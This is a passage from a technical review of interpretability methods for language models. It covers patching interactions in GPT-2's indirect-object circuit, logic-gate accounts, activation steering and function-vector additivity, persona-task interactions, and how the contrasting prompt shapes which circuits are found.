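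Three of the heads labelled as backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were there, although Wang and colleagues had found that they behave much like name movers. The disagreement may come partly from the method, since Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' output with its average over many three-name prompts instead of its value on a single one.

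### Why the induction heads have no effect alone

For L5H5 and L3H0, nearly all of the NIE is interaction. Both heads pass on the information that the second name is the repeated one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the heads' near-zero PIE to the fact that the three-name prompt contains no repetition for the detection mechanism to find.

There is probably another reason. Suppose an experimenter inserts L5H5's clean output into the run on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and the later heads read it perfectly. The model would then avoid the second name and favor Alice over Bob. But the experimenter is measuring how much it favors Mary over John, and the name movers can't copy names that aren't in the prompt. L5H5 could therefore work perfectly and still have a PIE of zero.

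This makes "pure" a misleading name for the denoising effect. The effect excludes the interaction with the clean run only because the experimenter measures it in the corrupted run, where the rest of the model may lack something the head depends on. The mixed run may also be unlike anything in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that causal interventions assume the states they create are realistic for the model, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. For example, no prompt would produce a state in which L9H9 promotes "Mary" after a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie.

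### Why closer prompts give smaller interactions

The obvious remedy is to use prompts that differ less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show mathematically why this should work. The later layers take as input the sum of the head's output and everything else in the residual stream. If those layers were linear, adding the head's clean output would change the result by the same amount regardless of what else the stream contained. An interaction therefore requires curvature, meaning that the effect of a small change depends on the starting point.

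Suppose that the later layers turn a single number z into z². On the corrupted prompt z is 1, the head's clean output adds 2 and the rest of the clean run adds 3. Then:

- Y00 = 1² = 1
- Y10 = (1 + 2)² = 9
- Y01 = (1 + 3)² = 16
- Y11 = (1 + 2 + 3)² = 36

The interaction is 36 − 9 − 16 + 1 = 12. This equals 2 × 3 × 2, the change in the head times the change in the rest times the curvature (the second derivative of z², which is 2). If the prompts are closer, so that both changes are halved to 1 and 1.5, the interaction falls to a quarter of its size, 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.

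In a real model the changes are long lists of numbers, and the general formula is

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the head's output, δ_B is the change in the rest, and H̄ is a table of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. It follows that INT can't be larger than the size of δ_M times the size of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. This is an upper limit, so a distant pair of prompts can still have a small interaction. The distance that matters is also between activations, and changing a single word may change those a great deal.

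Consistent with the theory, the agreement between the two rankings rose from 0.509 to 0.919 when the prompts used swapped names instead of three new ones, and the interactions almost disappeared.

### The price of a close match

With swapped names, noising and denoising nearly agree, but both miss important parts of the circuit. Noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, not even L5H5, which ranks second with the three-name prompts. This is presumably because the induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name. If the second name is the repeated one in both prompts, their output is nearly the same on both, so replacing one output with the other has almost no effect.

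If δ_M is zero in the formula, INT, PIE and NIE are all zero. A small interaction can therefore mean either that a head's effect is additive or that the prompts didn't test the head, so experimenters who choose the pair with the smallest interaction may be choosing the one that tests the least.

Choosing a prompt pair poses the same problem as choosing a baseline for a brain scan. Here, though, we can see what the closer match removes, because earlier experiments had shown that the induction heads matter.

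The dilemma also depends on which feature of the prompt changes, not only on how much changes. Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate-token heads together, using output from two other kinds of sentence. Output from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the repeated name was in the other position, the figure was at least 88%. One way to change the position is to reverse the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This prompt is about as close to the clean prompt as the swapped version is, and has the same answer, but it changes what the induction heads pass on.

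So a close pair can reveal these heads if it changes the right property, but an experimenter has to suspect that position matters before choosing such a pair. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to work out what each component does, and a wide range of changes to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete. This seems sensible, and other studies have since varied the contrasting prompt more widely.

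### Removing all the heads does less damage

Interactions also affect whole circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of the circuit's 26 heads with their output on a three-name prompt, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Replacing the output of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result wasn't caused by averaging.

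A two-by-two table of the average falls shows why:

| | Circuit intact | Circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Other 118 heads intact | 0 | 4.75 |
| Other 118 heads ablated | 1.44 | 3.68 |

Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.08 when the circuit is gone. The heads' effect changes from helpful to harmful, which is another crossover interaction.

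If the logit difference starts at about 3.56, ablating the circuit lowers it to about −1.2, so "John" now has a higher logit than "Mary". Ablating the remaining heads brings the difference to about −0.1, which makes the two logits nearly equal. Treating the fall of 4.75 as the circuit's contribution would attribute more to the circuit than the entire original difference in favor of "Mary".

The second row of the table also gives a lower estimate than Wang and colleagues' of how well the circuit works by itself. They found that it kept 87% of the logit difference when they ablated everything else, but a fall of 1.44 from 3.56 would leave only 60%. Wang and colleagues ablated heads using averages over three-name prompts, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used one three-name prompt at a time and replaced each head's output at every position in the prompt.

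Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence against their own circuit by searching for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The two differed little when random sets or whole groups of heads were removed, but a search designed to find the worst sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. They concluded that their account was incomplete.

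The same problem occurs with MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, and in a task that doesn't involve names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. In this task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the model's score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891. Each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time underestimates both.

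### AND, OR and addition

Before this analysis, researchers already knew that noising and denoising can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda explained it with logic gates. Suppose that component C is active only if A and B are both clean (an AND gate), or if at least one of them is (an OR gate). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, in which the contributions of A and B simply add. Here is C's activity in each case, with the three quantities for A:

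| Gate | Neither clean | A clean | B clean | Both clean | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Addition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising finds both inputs to an AND gate and neither input to an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising tests whether a component is necessary, that denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and that the two are not symmetric. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, uses the same distinction, though it also calls denoising "the symmetric choice".

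Logic gates are a good description of much of the circuit. L5H5 looks like an input to an AND gate, because its effect depends on the later heads and the right names, and L9H9 looks like an input to an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda say that backup usually replaces only part of what is lost. They cite a study in which it replaced about 70%, which would leave the original component visible at 30% of its strength. By a similar calculation, L9H9 is visible at only 11% (0.294 ÷ 2.575), and L9H6 has the wrong sign, so their reassurance is too optimistic for the name movers.

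Automated methods have particular trouble with OR gates, where either of two connections is enough. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a search that starts at the output and tests one connection at a time by corrupting it. Corrupting the first connection in an OR gate makes no difference, so the search discards it. Corrupting the second then breaks the model, so the search keeps whichever connection it tests last.

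Chen and colleagues propose running each search with both noising and denoising. If only noising finds a connection, they class it as part of an AND gate; if only denoising finds it, as part of an OR gate; and if both find it, as additive. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function and the AND gates joined heads with different functions, which makes sense if OR gates represent backup. Circuits from the combined method varied less between runs but reproduced the model's behaviour no better than circuits from noising alone, so Chen and colleagues describe the benefit as mainly theoretical. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme.

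Sorting connections this way discards the sizes of the effects. Suppose we apply Chen and colleagues' rule to heads instead of connections and take the top 26 from each ranking. L9H9 is in both lists, at ranks 1 and 12, and so is L5H5, at ranks 19 and 2. The rule would therefore class both heads as additive, although one is nearly a pure case of OR and the other of AND.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues raise a different criticism, that more than one kind of relationship can produce a positive INT. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, but ablating an S-inhibition head lowered the induction heads' NIE and raised the negative name movers' NIE. The researchers say that only the induction heads fit the AND/OR account.

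This example is weaker than it seems. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, the NIE of L10H7 changes from −1.25 to −0.62. The figure rises because L10H7 lowers the score by less, so its effect too is smaller when the earlier head is missing. An AND gate whose output lowers the score would behave the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda's gates don't include this kind, but the basic idea still holds if it is added.

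The reversals are better evidence against the gates. L10H7 hurts performance when the name movers are present and helps when they are absent. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is present and hurt performance when it is absent. Neither an AND gate nor an OR gate can produce such a reversal, because a clean input to either one helps or makes no difference.

### Reporting the interaction

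Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise researchers to report interactions instead of trying to remove them. They find that each of the several removal methods they consider hides something. Swapping the names hides the induction heads. Ranking heads by PIE instead of NIE leaves eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads out of the top 26. Ranking them by NIE moves four backup heads that behave like name movers from ranks between 4 and 12 down to ranks between 15 and 128.

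The advice takes little compute to follow for single heads. Anyone who has noised a head needs only one more patched run to denoise it, and the difference between the two results is INT. Doing both for all 144 heads takes 290 runs per prompt pair. Following the advice would have prevented the most serious mistake, reporting either 2.575 or 0.294 as the importance of L9H9 without mentioning the other figure.

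Reporting INT is also more informative than only naming an AND or an OR gate, because it keeps the size of the effect. The gate labels are still useful for choosing the next experiment. A researcher who suspects backup should try denoising or ablate several heads together, and one who suspects that a head depends on others should try noising. INT and the gate labels can be used together, since the sign of INT separates the ideal gates and its size shows how closely a real head resembles one.

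INT doesn't identify the other heads involved, though. L10H10 has a clearly negative INT (−0.368), which suggests that another component can perform the same function. Ablating the name movers, the natural candidates, leaves L10H10's effect almost unchanged. Finding the partners requires testing combinations, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of all sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that measuring INT doesn't avoid this search, but hope it can help narrow the search.

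They could interpret their values mainly because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups. They treat those groups as an independent check, but the groups are only partly independent, because Wang and colleagues found the heads by patching from three-name prompts, the same kind of prompt that makes the interactions large. Wang and colleagues' attention patterns and copying tests are more independent.

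Most models have no such labels. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names. Noising and denoising hardly agree in that model. A large INT there would be a reason not to rely on either ranking, but a researcher would still have to work out what the heads are doing.

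## Persona and task prompts in a two-by-two design

Besides patching activations between two prompts, researchers can subtract one prompt's activations from the other's and use the resulting vector (a list of numbers) on unrelated prompts. If the two prompts differ only in a trait or a task, the vector should represent that trait or task, and adding it to another run's activations should produce the same change. This is a literal form of pure insertion, because the experimenter inserts the result of the subtraction into a new task.

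### Vectors from subtraction

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a simple version called activation addition:

1. Run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", and record the residual stream at one layer.
2. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations.
3. Multiply the difference by a number that sets its strength.
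4. Add the result at the same layer while the model processes another prompt.

The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers picked the most striking examples, but they also tested a wedding vector more systematically. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

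Turner and colleagues explain this by supposing that the direction from hate to love stays roughly the same across many inputs. In a factorial design, that would mean little or no interaction between the trait and the rest of the prompt. Successful steering is a weak test of this, because the vector can push the output roughly the right way even when the interaction is large.

The method also needs a good pair of prompts. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". The difference between their activations translates into tokens about food rather than temperature. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition as a generalisation to many pairs. It averages out accidental differences like this one but, like a conjunction analysis, can't remove a confound that all the pairs share.

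### Vectors for tasks

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for vectors that represent whole tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. They showed the model prompts with worked examples and averaged each attention head's output across these prompts. They then patched the averages into prompts with shuffled answers to find which heads did most to restore the right answer. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect (ten in the model GPT-J). The choice of heads therefore depends on a difference between two prompts, though the vector itself isn't such a difference.

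Adding function vectors to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, measured on words that the model got right when it had examples.

Todd and colleagues also ran an early two-by-two test. The model sees a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and the four tasks have these answers:

| | Copy the country | Give its capital |
|---|---|---|
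| First in the list | Italy | Rome |
| Last in the list | France | Paris |

If position and operation add, the vector for the last cell follows from the other three:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy.

The researchers compared this calculated vector with one extracted from examples of the combined task. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy for four of the eight operations they tried, always on the last item:

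| Operation | Ten examples in the prompt | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The calculated vector did better than the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, and Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors can be combined to some extent. That is true in practice, but it's poor evidence for additivity. If position and operation added exactly, the two vectors would be identical and score the same. Scores of 60% and 15% show that the vectors differ, so there was an interaction, and leaving it out happened to help.

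The method doesn't carry over reliably to other models either. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models. Results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement.

### "As X, do Y"

People often give a language model a role and a task together, as in "As Warren Buffett, write a haiku about Monday mornings". Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the effects of the role and the task add. The design is the one from the 1996 object-naming experiment, with activations in place of blood flow. Each h below is the residual stream at one layer and one token:

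| | Give advice about a difficult decision | Write a haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A thoughtful person | h_BB | h_BY |
| Warren Buffett | h_XB | h_XY |

The effects are:

persona effect: Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB

task effect: Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB

interaction = h_XY − h_XB − h_BY + h_BB

This is the usual formula for an interaction, except that every term is a vector, so the interaction is too. The baseline has its own persona and task, so Δ_X represents how Buffett differs from a thoughtful person when both give advice.

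Xu then replaced h_XY with the additive prediction, h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y, and let the model continue. The additive prediction equals h_XY minus the interaction, so this ablates the interaction at one layer and one token. If the output hardly changes, the interaction there had little effect on it.

To measure the change, Xu compared the model's predictions with and without the replacement over the next ten tokens, feeding in the same text both times. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prediction is

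KL = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the unaltered and altered models give each token. It is zero if the predictions are identical. With only two possible tokens, lowering the probability of one from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a divergence of about 0.04, and lowering it to 0.15 gives about 1.4.

Xu tested three small models: Gemma-2-2B and the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The first experiment combined four personas (Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks, making 12 combinations. A larger experiment, on Gemma and the smaller Qwen model, combined eight longer personas, such as a doctor and a chef, with six tasks, making 48.

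### Where the sum is good enough

These are the median divergences for Gemma on the 12 combinations:

| Layer | Last prompt token | First generated token | Second generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 18 | 1.371 | not given | not given |

At the last prompt token, the additive prediction is an almost perfect substitute at layer 6 but a poor one at layer 18. It works until later layers at the generated tokens, and also in the Qwen models, where the median at the last prompt token was 0.065 at layer 15 of the smaller model and 0.074 at layer 20 of the larger one.

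On the 48 combinations, Gemma's median divergences at the last prompt token were 0.072 at layer 10, 0.229 at layer 14 and 0.518 at layer 18. Xu says the longer personas produced larger divergences. This is true at layer 10, but at layers 14 and 18 they produced smaller divergences than the short personas.

The divergence at layer 6 may be tiny even if the effects don't add. Early in the network, the last token may not yet hold much information about the persona or the task, and later layers can still read both from the rest of the prompt. In that case, almost any reasonable replacement would give a similarly small divergence. Substituting h_BB, which contains neither the persona nor the task, would be a useful control, but Xu doesn't report it. If that substitution also gave a divergence near 0.0004, the layer-6 result would not be evidence about whether the effects add.

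The evidence from layer 14 is more informative because we can estimate the size of the interaction there. Xu reports the cosine of the angle between the combined effect, h_XY − h_BB, and the sum Δ_X + Δ_Y. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. The median cosine was 0.874 at the last prompt token and 0.935 at the first generated token, or angles of about 29 and 21 degrees.

The interaction is the difference between these two vectors. If θ is the angle between them, the interaction must be at least sin θ times as long as the combined effect. That makes it at least 49% as long at the last prompt token and at least 35% as long at the first generated token. Yet removing the interaction at the first generated token gave a median divergence of only 0.049.

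So a large interaction in the activations can have a small effect on the output. Later components may be mostly insensitive to the interaction's direction. Xu suggests another possible reason, that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component processes it. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) would be identical after rescaling. But rescaling could only remove the part of the interaction that changes the overall length of the residual stream, and Xu didn't test this explanation.

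In ordinary steering too, the size of an activation difference can be a poor guide to its effect. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples had no meaningful relationship to how well the resulting vector worked.

### Removing the persona

Xu also checked whether the model's longer answers still reflected the persona. Each of the eight long personas had a list of typical words, such as "redundancy" for the engineer and "symptoms" for the doctor. The model wrote 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations of persona and task. Xu made the changes in the middle two rows at layer 14, at the last prompt token:

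| Condition | Answers with at least one typical word | Average number of different typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.7% (16 of 24) | 1.21 |
| Additive prediction substituted | 58.3% (14 of 24) | 0.92 |
| Persona effect subtracted | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 0.96 |
| Persona text deleted | 4.2% (1 of 24) | 0.08 |

Xu takes the second row as confirmation that the additive prediction preserves the persona, but in the third row, subtracting the persona effect preserved the persona just as well. The test gives nearly the same result whether the experimenter keeps the persona effect or subtracts it, so we can't use it to judge whether the additive prediction was right.

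The persona's effect persists after a change to the residual stream at one token because the persona text is still in the prompt. The change doesn't affect what the model has stored for the other tokens, so attention heads can still read from "a primary-care physician who has practiced for 25 years" each time the model writes a word.

The subtraction was also incomplete. Xu measured Δ_X while the model was giving advice, so subtracting it during a different task leaves h_BY plus the interaction. To remove the persona fully at that point, Xu would have had to substitute h_BY.

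### Using the vector without the text

For the opposite test, Xu started with a prompt that said only "As a thoughtful person" and inserted activations for the long persona, aiming to match the model's output on the full persona prompt. Without insertion, the median divergence from that output was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at layer 14 lowered it by about 7%, to 2.84. Inserting it at several layers was no better, and with seven or nine layers the divergence was back above 3.

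The main problem is that one token can't replace a whole passage of text, so this result doesn't show that additivity failed. When Xu inserted the true h_XY, which includes the interaction, the divergence fell by only about 13%, to 2.64. Even a perfect prediction of the activations would therefore have recovered little.

Additivity at one layer and token is thus a much narrower claim than additivity of the behaviour. Xu reaches a similar conclusion and limits the positive result to the early and middle layers around the start of the answer. The tests covered only models with at most 3 billion parameters, English prompts and single exchanges. Xu didn't work out which pairs of persona and task interact most. The interaction may well differ between a doctor reviewing a software design and a doctor recommending a book.

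### Tasks that need an interaction

Larger models can switch tasks when researchers insert a vector at more than one token. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B numbered facts and asked whether the connection in fact 1 was present. They then added the average difference between activations for "Fact 2" and "Fact 1" questions to the tokens from the number in the question through the end of the prompt, and also ran the reverse switch. Both models gave the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random changes of the same kind left every answer unchanged.

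The insertion worked because it changed how the rest of the model ran. In one of Gemma's attention heads, the share of the response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 percentage points. This clearly violates pure insertion, and the model couldn't have switched tasks without a change like it. Mohapatra and Bassett also added the same "present minus absent" difference for a single fact under different instructions. In Gemma, it moved the answer by 13 to 17 logits more when the question depended on that fact. Any model that follows instructions must have this interaction, because a fact should affect the answer only when the question depends on it.

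Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, studied a task where the answer itself is an interaction. In one example, a conference runs between January and March, which is the same length of time as between May and another month, and the model should answer "July". If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, the answer is C + (B − A), with January following December.

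No single month gives any information about the answer. If A is January, for instance, every gap between A and B is equally common across the full set of prompts, so averaging over B and C removes the gap completely. The researchers split the activations at the last token into an average, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. They then removed one part at a time from Llama-3.1-8B:

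- Removing the interaction of A and B did most damage around layers 15 to 17, where the model is presumably still working out the gap.
- Removing the three-way interaction sharply lowered accuracy from about layer 18.
- Removing the interaction of B and C, or of C and A, had little effect at any layer.

In the later layers, keeping only the average and the three-way interaction gave higher accuracy than leaving the model unchanged. Xu's additive prediction would have left out that interaction.

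The two interactions that hardly mattered also followed a strong pattern based on the gap between their two months. Arora and colleagues' controls suggest that this pattern can arise just because both months appear in the prompt. A regular pattern in an interaction is therefore no better a guide to its importance than its size is.

Interactions also show up in what models can recall. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task. The interaction accounted for about 4% of the variance early in training and 21% to 23% after post-training, so how well a model recalls a fact depends partly on how someone asks for it. Some of the interaction could come from the measurement scale, since a log-probability can't rise above zero and a fact the model already recalls well has little room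 to improve.

### Adding two vectors at once

Additivity matters in practice to people who steer models, because they may want several traits at once. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, extracted vectors for the output language, for brevity and for a safety-related behaviour, then added them in pairs to four models. They inserted each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. The vectors for language and the safety-related behaviour combined well, and on average did better than asking for both traits in the prompt. The vectors for language and brevity generally did worse than the prompt.

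Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal (at right angles). Orthogonality plausibly keeps one vector from cancelling another, but it doesn't make their effects additive. Suppose one trait alone changes the activations by (1, 0, 0), another by (0, 1, 0), and both together by (1, 1, 5). The separate vectors are orthogonal, yet the interaction, (0, 0, 5), is larger than either. A researcher can detect it only by measuring the activations when both traits are present.

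*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) takes this more direct route for personality traits. It extracts a vector for each combination of traits and measures how much of that vector the single-trait vectors explain. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) trains separate vectors for giving opposites and for translating into French. Their sum works fairly well for giving the opposite in French, but a vector trained on the combined task works better.

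Mathematical definitions are an unusually clean test case because they state exactly what one concept adds to another. For example, a group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compared the vectors for 21 pairs of structures that differ by one such requirement. If requirements combined additively, the same requirement should produce the same difference vector in every pair, and the cosine between these differences should be near 1. The average cosine was between 0.03 and 0.06, only slightly higher than for pairs that differed by unrelated requirements.

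## What changes when the contrasting prompt changes

In the indirect-object task, the induction heads seemed to matter when researchers compared the clean prompt with some altered prompts but not with others. Three studies from 2026 vary the comparison deliberately, using multiple-choice questions, a copying task and arithmetic.

### Swapping the letter or the content

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then give that option's letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used school science questions and trivial ones such as "This object is white. What color is this object?", and altered the prompts in two ways:

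| Version | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (A) white (B) grey (C) black (D) brown | A |
| Letters swapped | (B) white (A) grey (C) black (D) brown | B |
| Contents swapped | (A) grey (B) white (C) black (D) brown | B |

Swapping the letters and swapping the contents both change the answer from A to B, but only swapping the contents moves "white" from first to second place in the list. A component that encodes only the position of the correct option does the same thing on the clean and letter-swapped prompts. Patching between the clean and content-swapped prompts can therefore reveal this component, while patching between the clean and letter-swapped prompts can't.

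This is why Wong and colleagues write that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". They cite Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. The task is to attach a letter to an option when the letters are swapped, and to find the right option and then give its letter when the contents are swapped.

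Wong and colleagues looked for the two steps with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations. They trained the probes on ordinary questions, where the first option is always A, and tested them on questions with shuffled letters. At the line break after the last option, the middle-layer predictions matched the right option's place in the list, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, the late-layer predictions matched the letter instead. This suggests the models choose an option, then look up its letter.

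The patching results fit this account less well. Patching the probes' directions at the line break after the last option had a negligible effect with either altered prompt. This is unsurprising for swapped letters, because the correct option stays in the same place and there is little to transfer. Swapping the contents moves the correct option, so the negligible effect there is more informative. The model may also store the choice at other tokens, or may not use it in the form that the probes detect.

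In another experiment, Wong and colleagues patched the line breaks after individual options. They transferred either the whole residual stream or only the one direction that indicates whether an option is correct. These are the scores for Llama, where 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean answer's logit:

| Patch into the option with | Letters swapped: correctness only | Letters swapped: everything | Contents swapped: correctness only | Contents swapped: everything |
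|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same content | −0.01 | 1.02 | −0.28 | 0.70 |
| The same letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal is coupled to the letter, but there is a simpler explanation for the low scores in the first row. "White" is the right option in all three prompts, so patching from "white" into "white" replaces one "correct" signal with another. Patching by letter changes the signal, because it puts the "correct" signal from "white" into "grey". The scores in the first row may therefore be low only because that comparison left the correctness signal unchanged.

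A single task can also yield several circuits if researchers alter its prompt in several ways. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used five kinds of altered prompt for one reasoning task. For example, changing a fact affects which premise the model should select, while changing a rule's conditions affects whether it should select another premise or stop. For each of three kinds of decision, about 3% of the attention heads restored most of the difference between the clean and altered prompts, and the sets of heads only partly overlapped. Ablating all three sets reduced the share of correct reasoning steps almost to zero, while ablating equally many random heads from the same layers did much less damage.

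### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits necessarily perform different computations by keeping the task fixed and changing only the words. Given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". The actual prompts contained five random words, the target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The altered prompt replaced this repetition with other random words.

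The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands. They then looked for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using an automated search that removes connections one at a time. They ran the search three times for each model and condition, with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

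The circuits differed between bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. An experimenter who subtracted the common-word circuit from the rare-word circuit would have some connections left over, and might attribute them to an extra operation for rare words.

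If that were right, those connections should help with rare words and not with common ones. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added the ones unique to a single condition. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this added:

| Model | Same condition | Other conditions | Random connections added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
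| 160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| 410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| 1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The connections attributed to one condition helped almost as much in the others, and they were not necessary. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70M parameters.

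Redundancy can explain this. As with the OR gates in GPT-2, the search may keep either of two interchangeable routes, and small differences between the prompts can determine which one. Repeated searches in the same band also differed a lot. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches.

The case against an extra operation isn't airtight:

- Whole circuits transferred unequally. In the largest model, rare-word circuits scored 92% on common words, but common-word circuits scored only 72% on rare words, which is what an extra operation for rare words would produce. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size. When they repeated the study with subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were no longer consistently bigger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.
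- The advantage in the same condition, 1.6 to 2.9 points, was statistically significant. The researchers suspect an artifact, because it was no longer significant when they replaced activations with zeros or averages. But with averages, the advantage in the three largest models was actually bigger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points. It was just less certain.
- When they swapped final-token activations between prompts from different bands, the models above 70M gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure comes from layers near the end of the network, where the activations may simply contain the answer.

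The models' answers also settled later for rare words, typically 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. Changing the vocabulary therefore changed when the copying happened, even though it probably added no operation.

### Two rules that the method could tell apart

A transfer test is useful only if it can detect different computations when they exist. To check whether it can, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy the token that followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised.

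Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not the table, and ablating MLPs did the reverse. The researchers established this before searching for circuits, so they knew from independent evidence that the rules used different components.

The search and transfer tests then gave the right answer in all six models. Two circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections on average, and two circuits for different rules shared 21%. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

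This makes it likely that the transfer test can detect differences. But attention heads and MLPs are an easy case. A small extra step inside a shared mechanism would be harder to detect, and this control doesn't test for one. Makou and colleagues estimate that their main experiment could reliably detect a same-condition advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

### Digits that ordinary probes miss

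*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can predict an intermediate value that a model didn't compute, and can fail to predict one that it did. Researchers usually train a probe to test whether a model computes such a value, for example a + b on the way to a + b − c. They take the probe's success as evidence that the model computed the value and its failure as evidence that it didn't.

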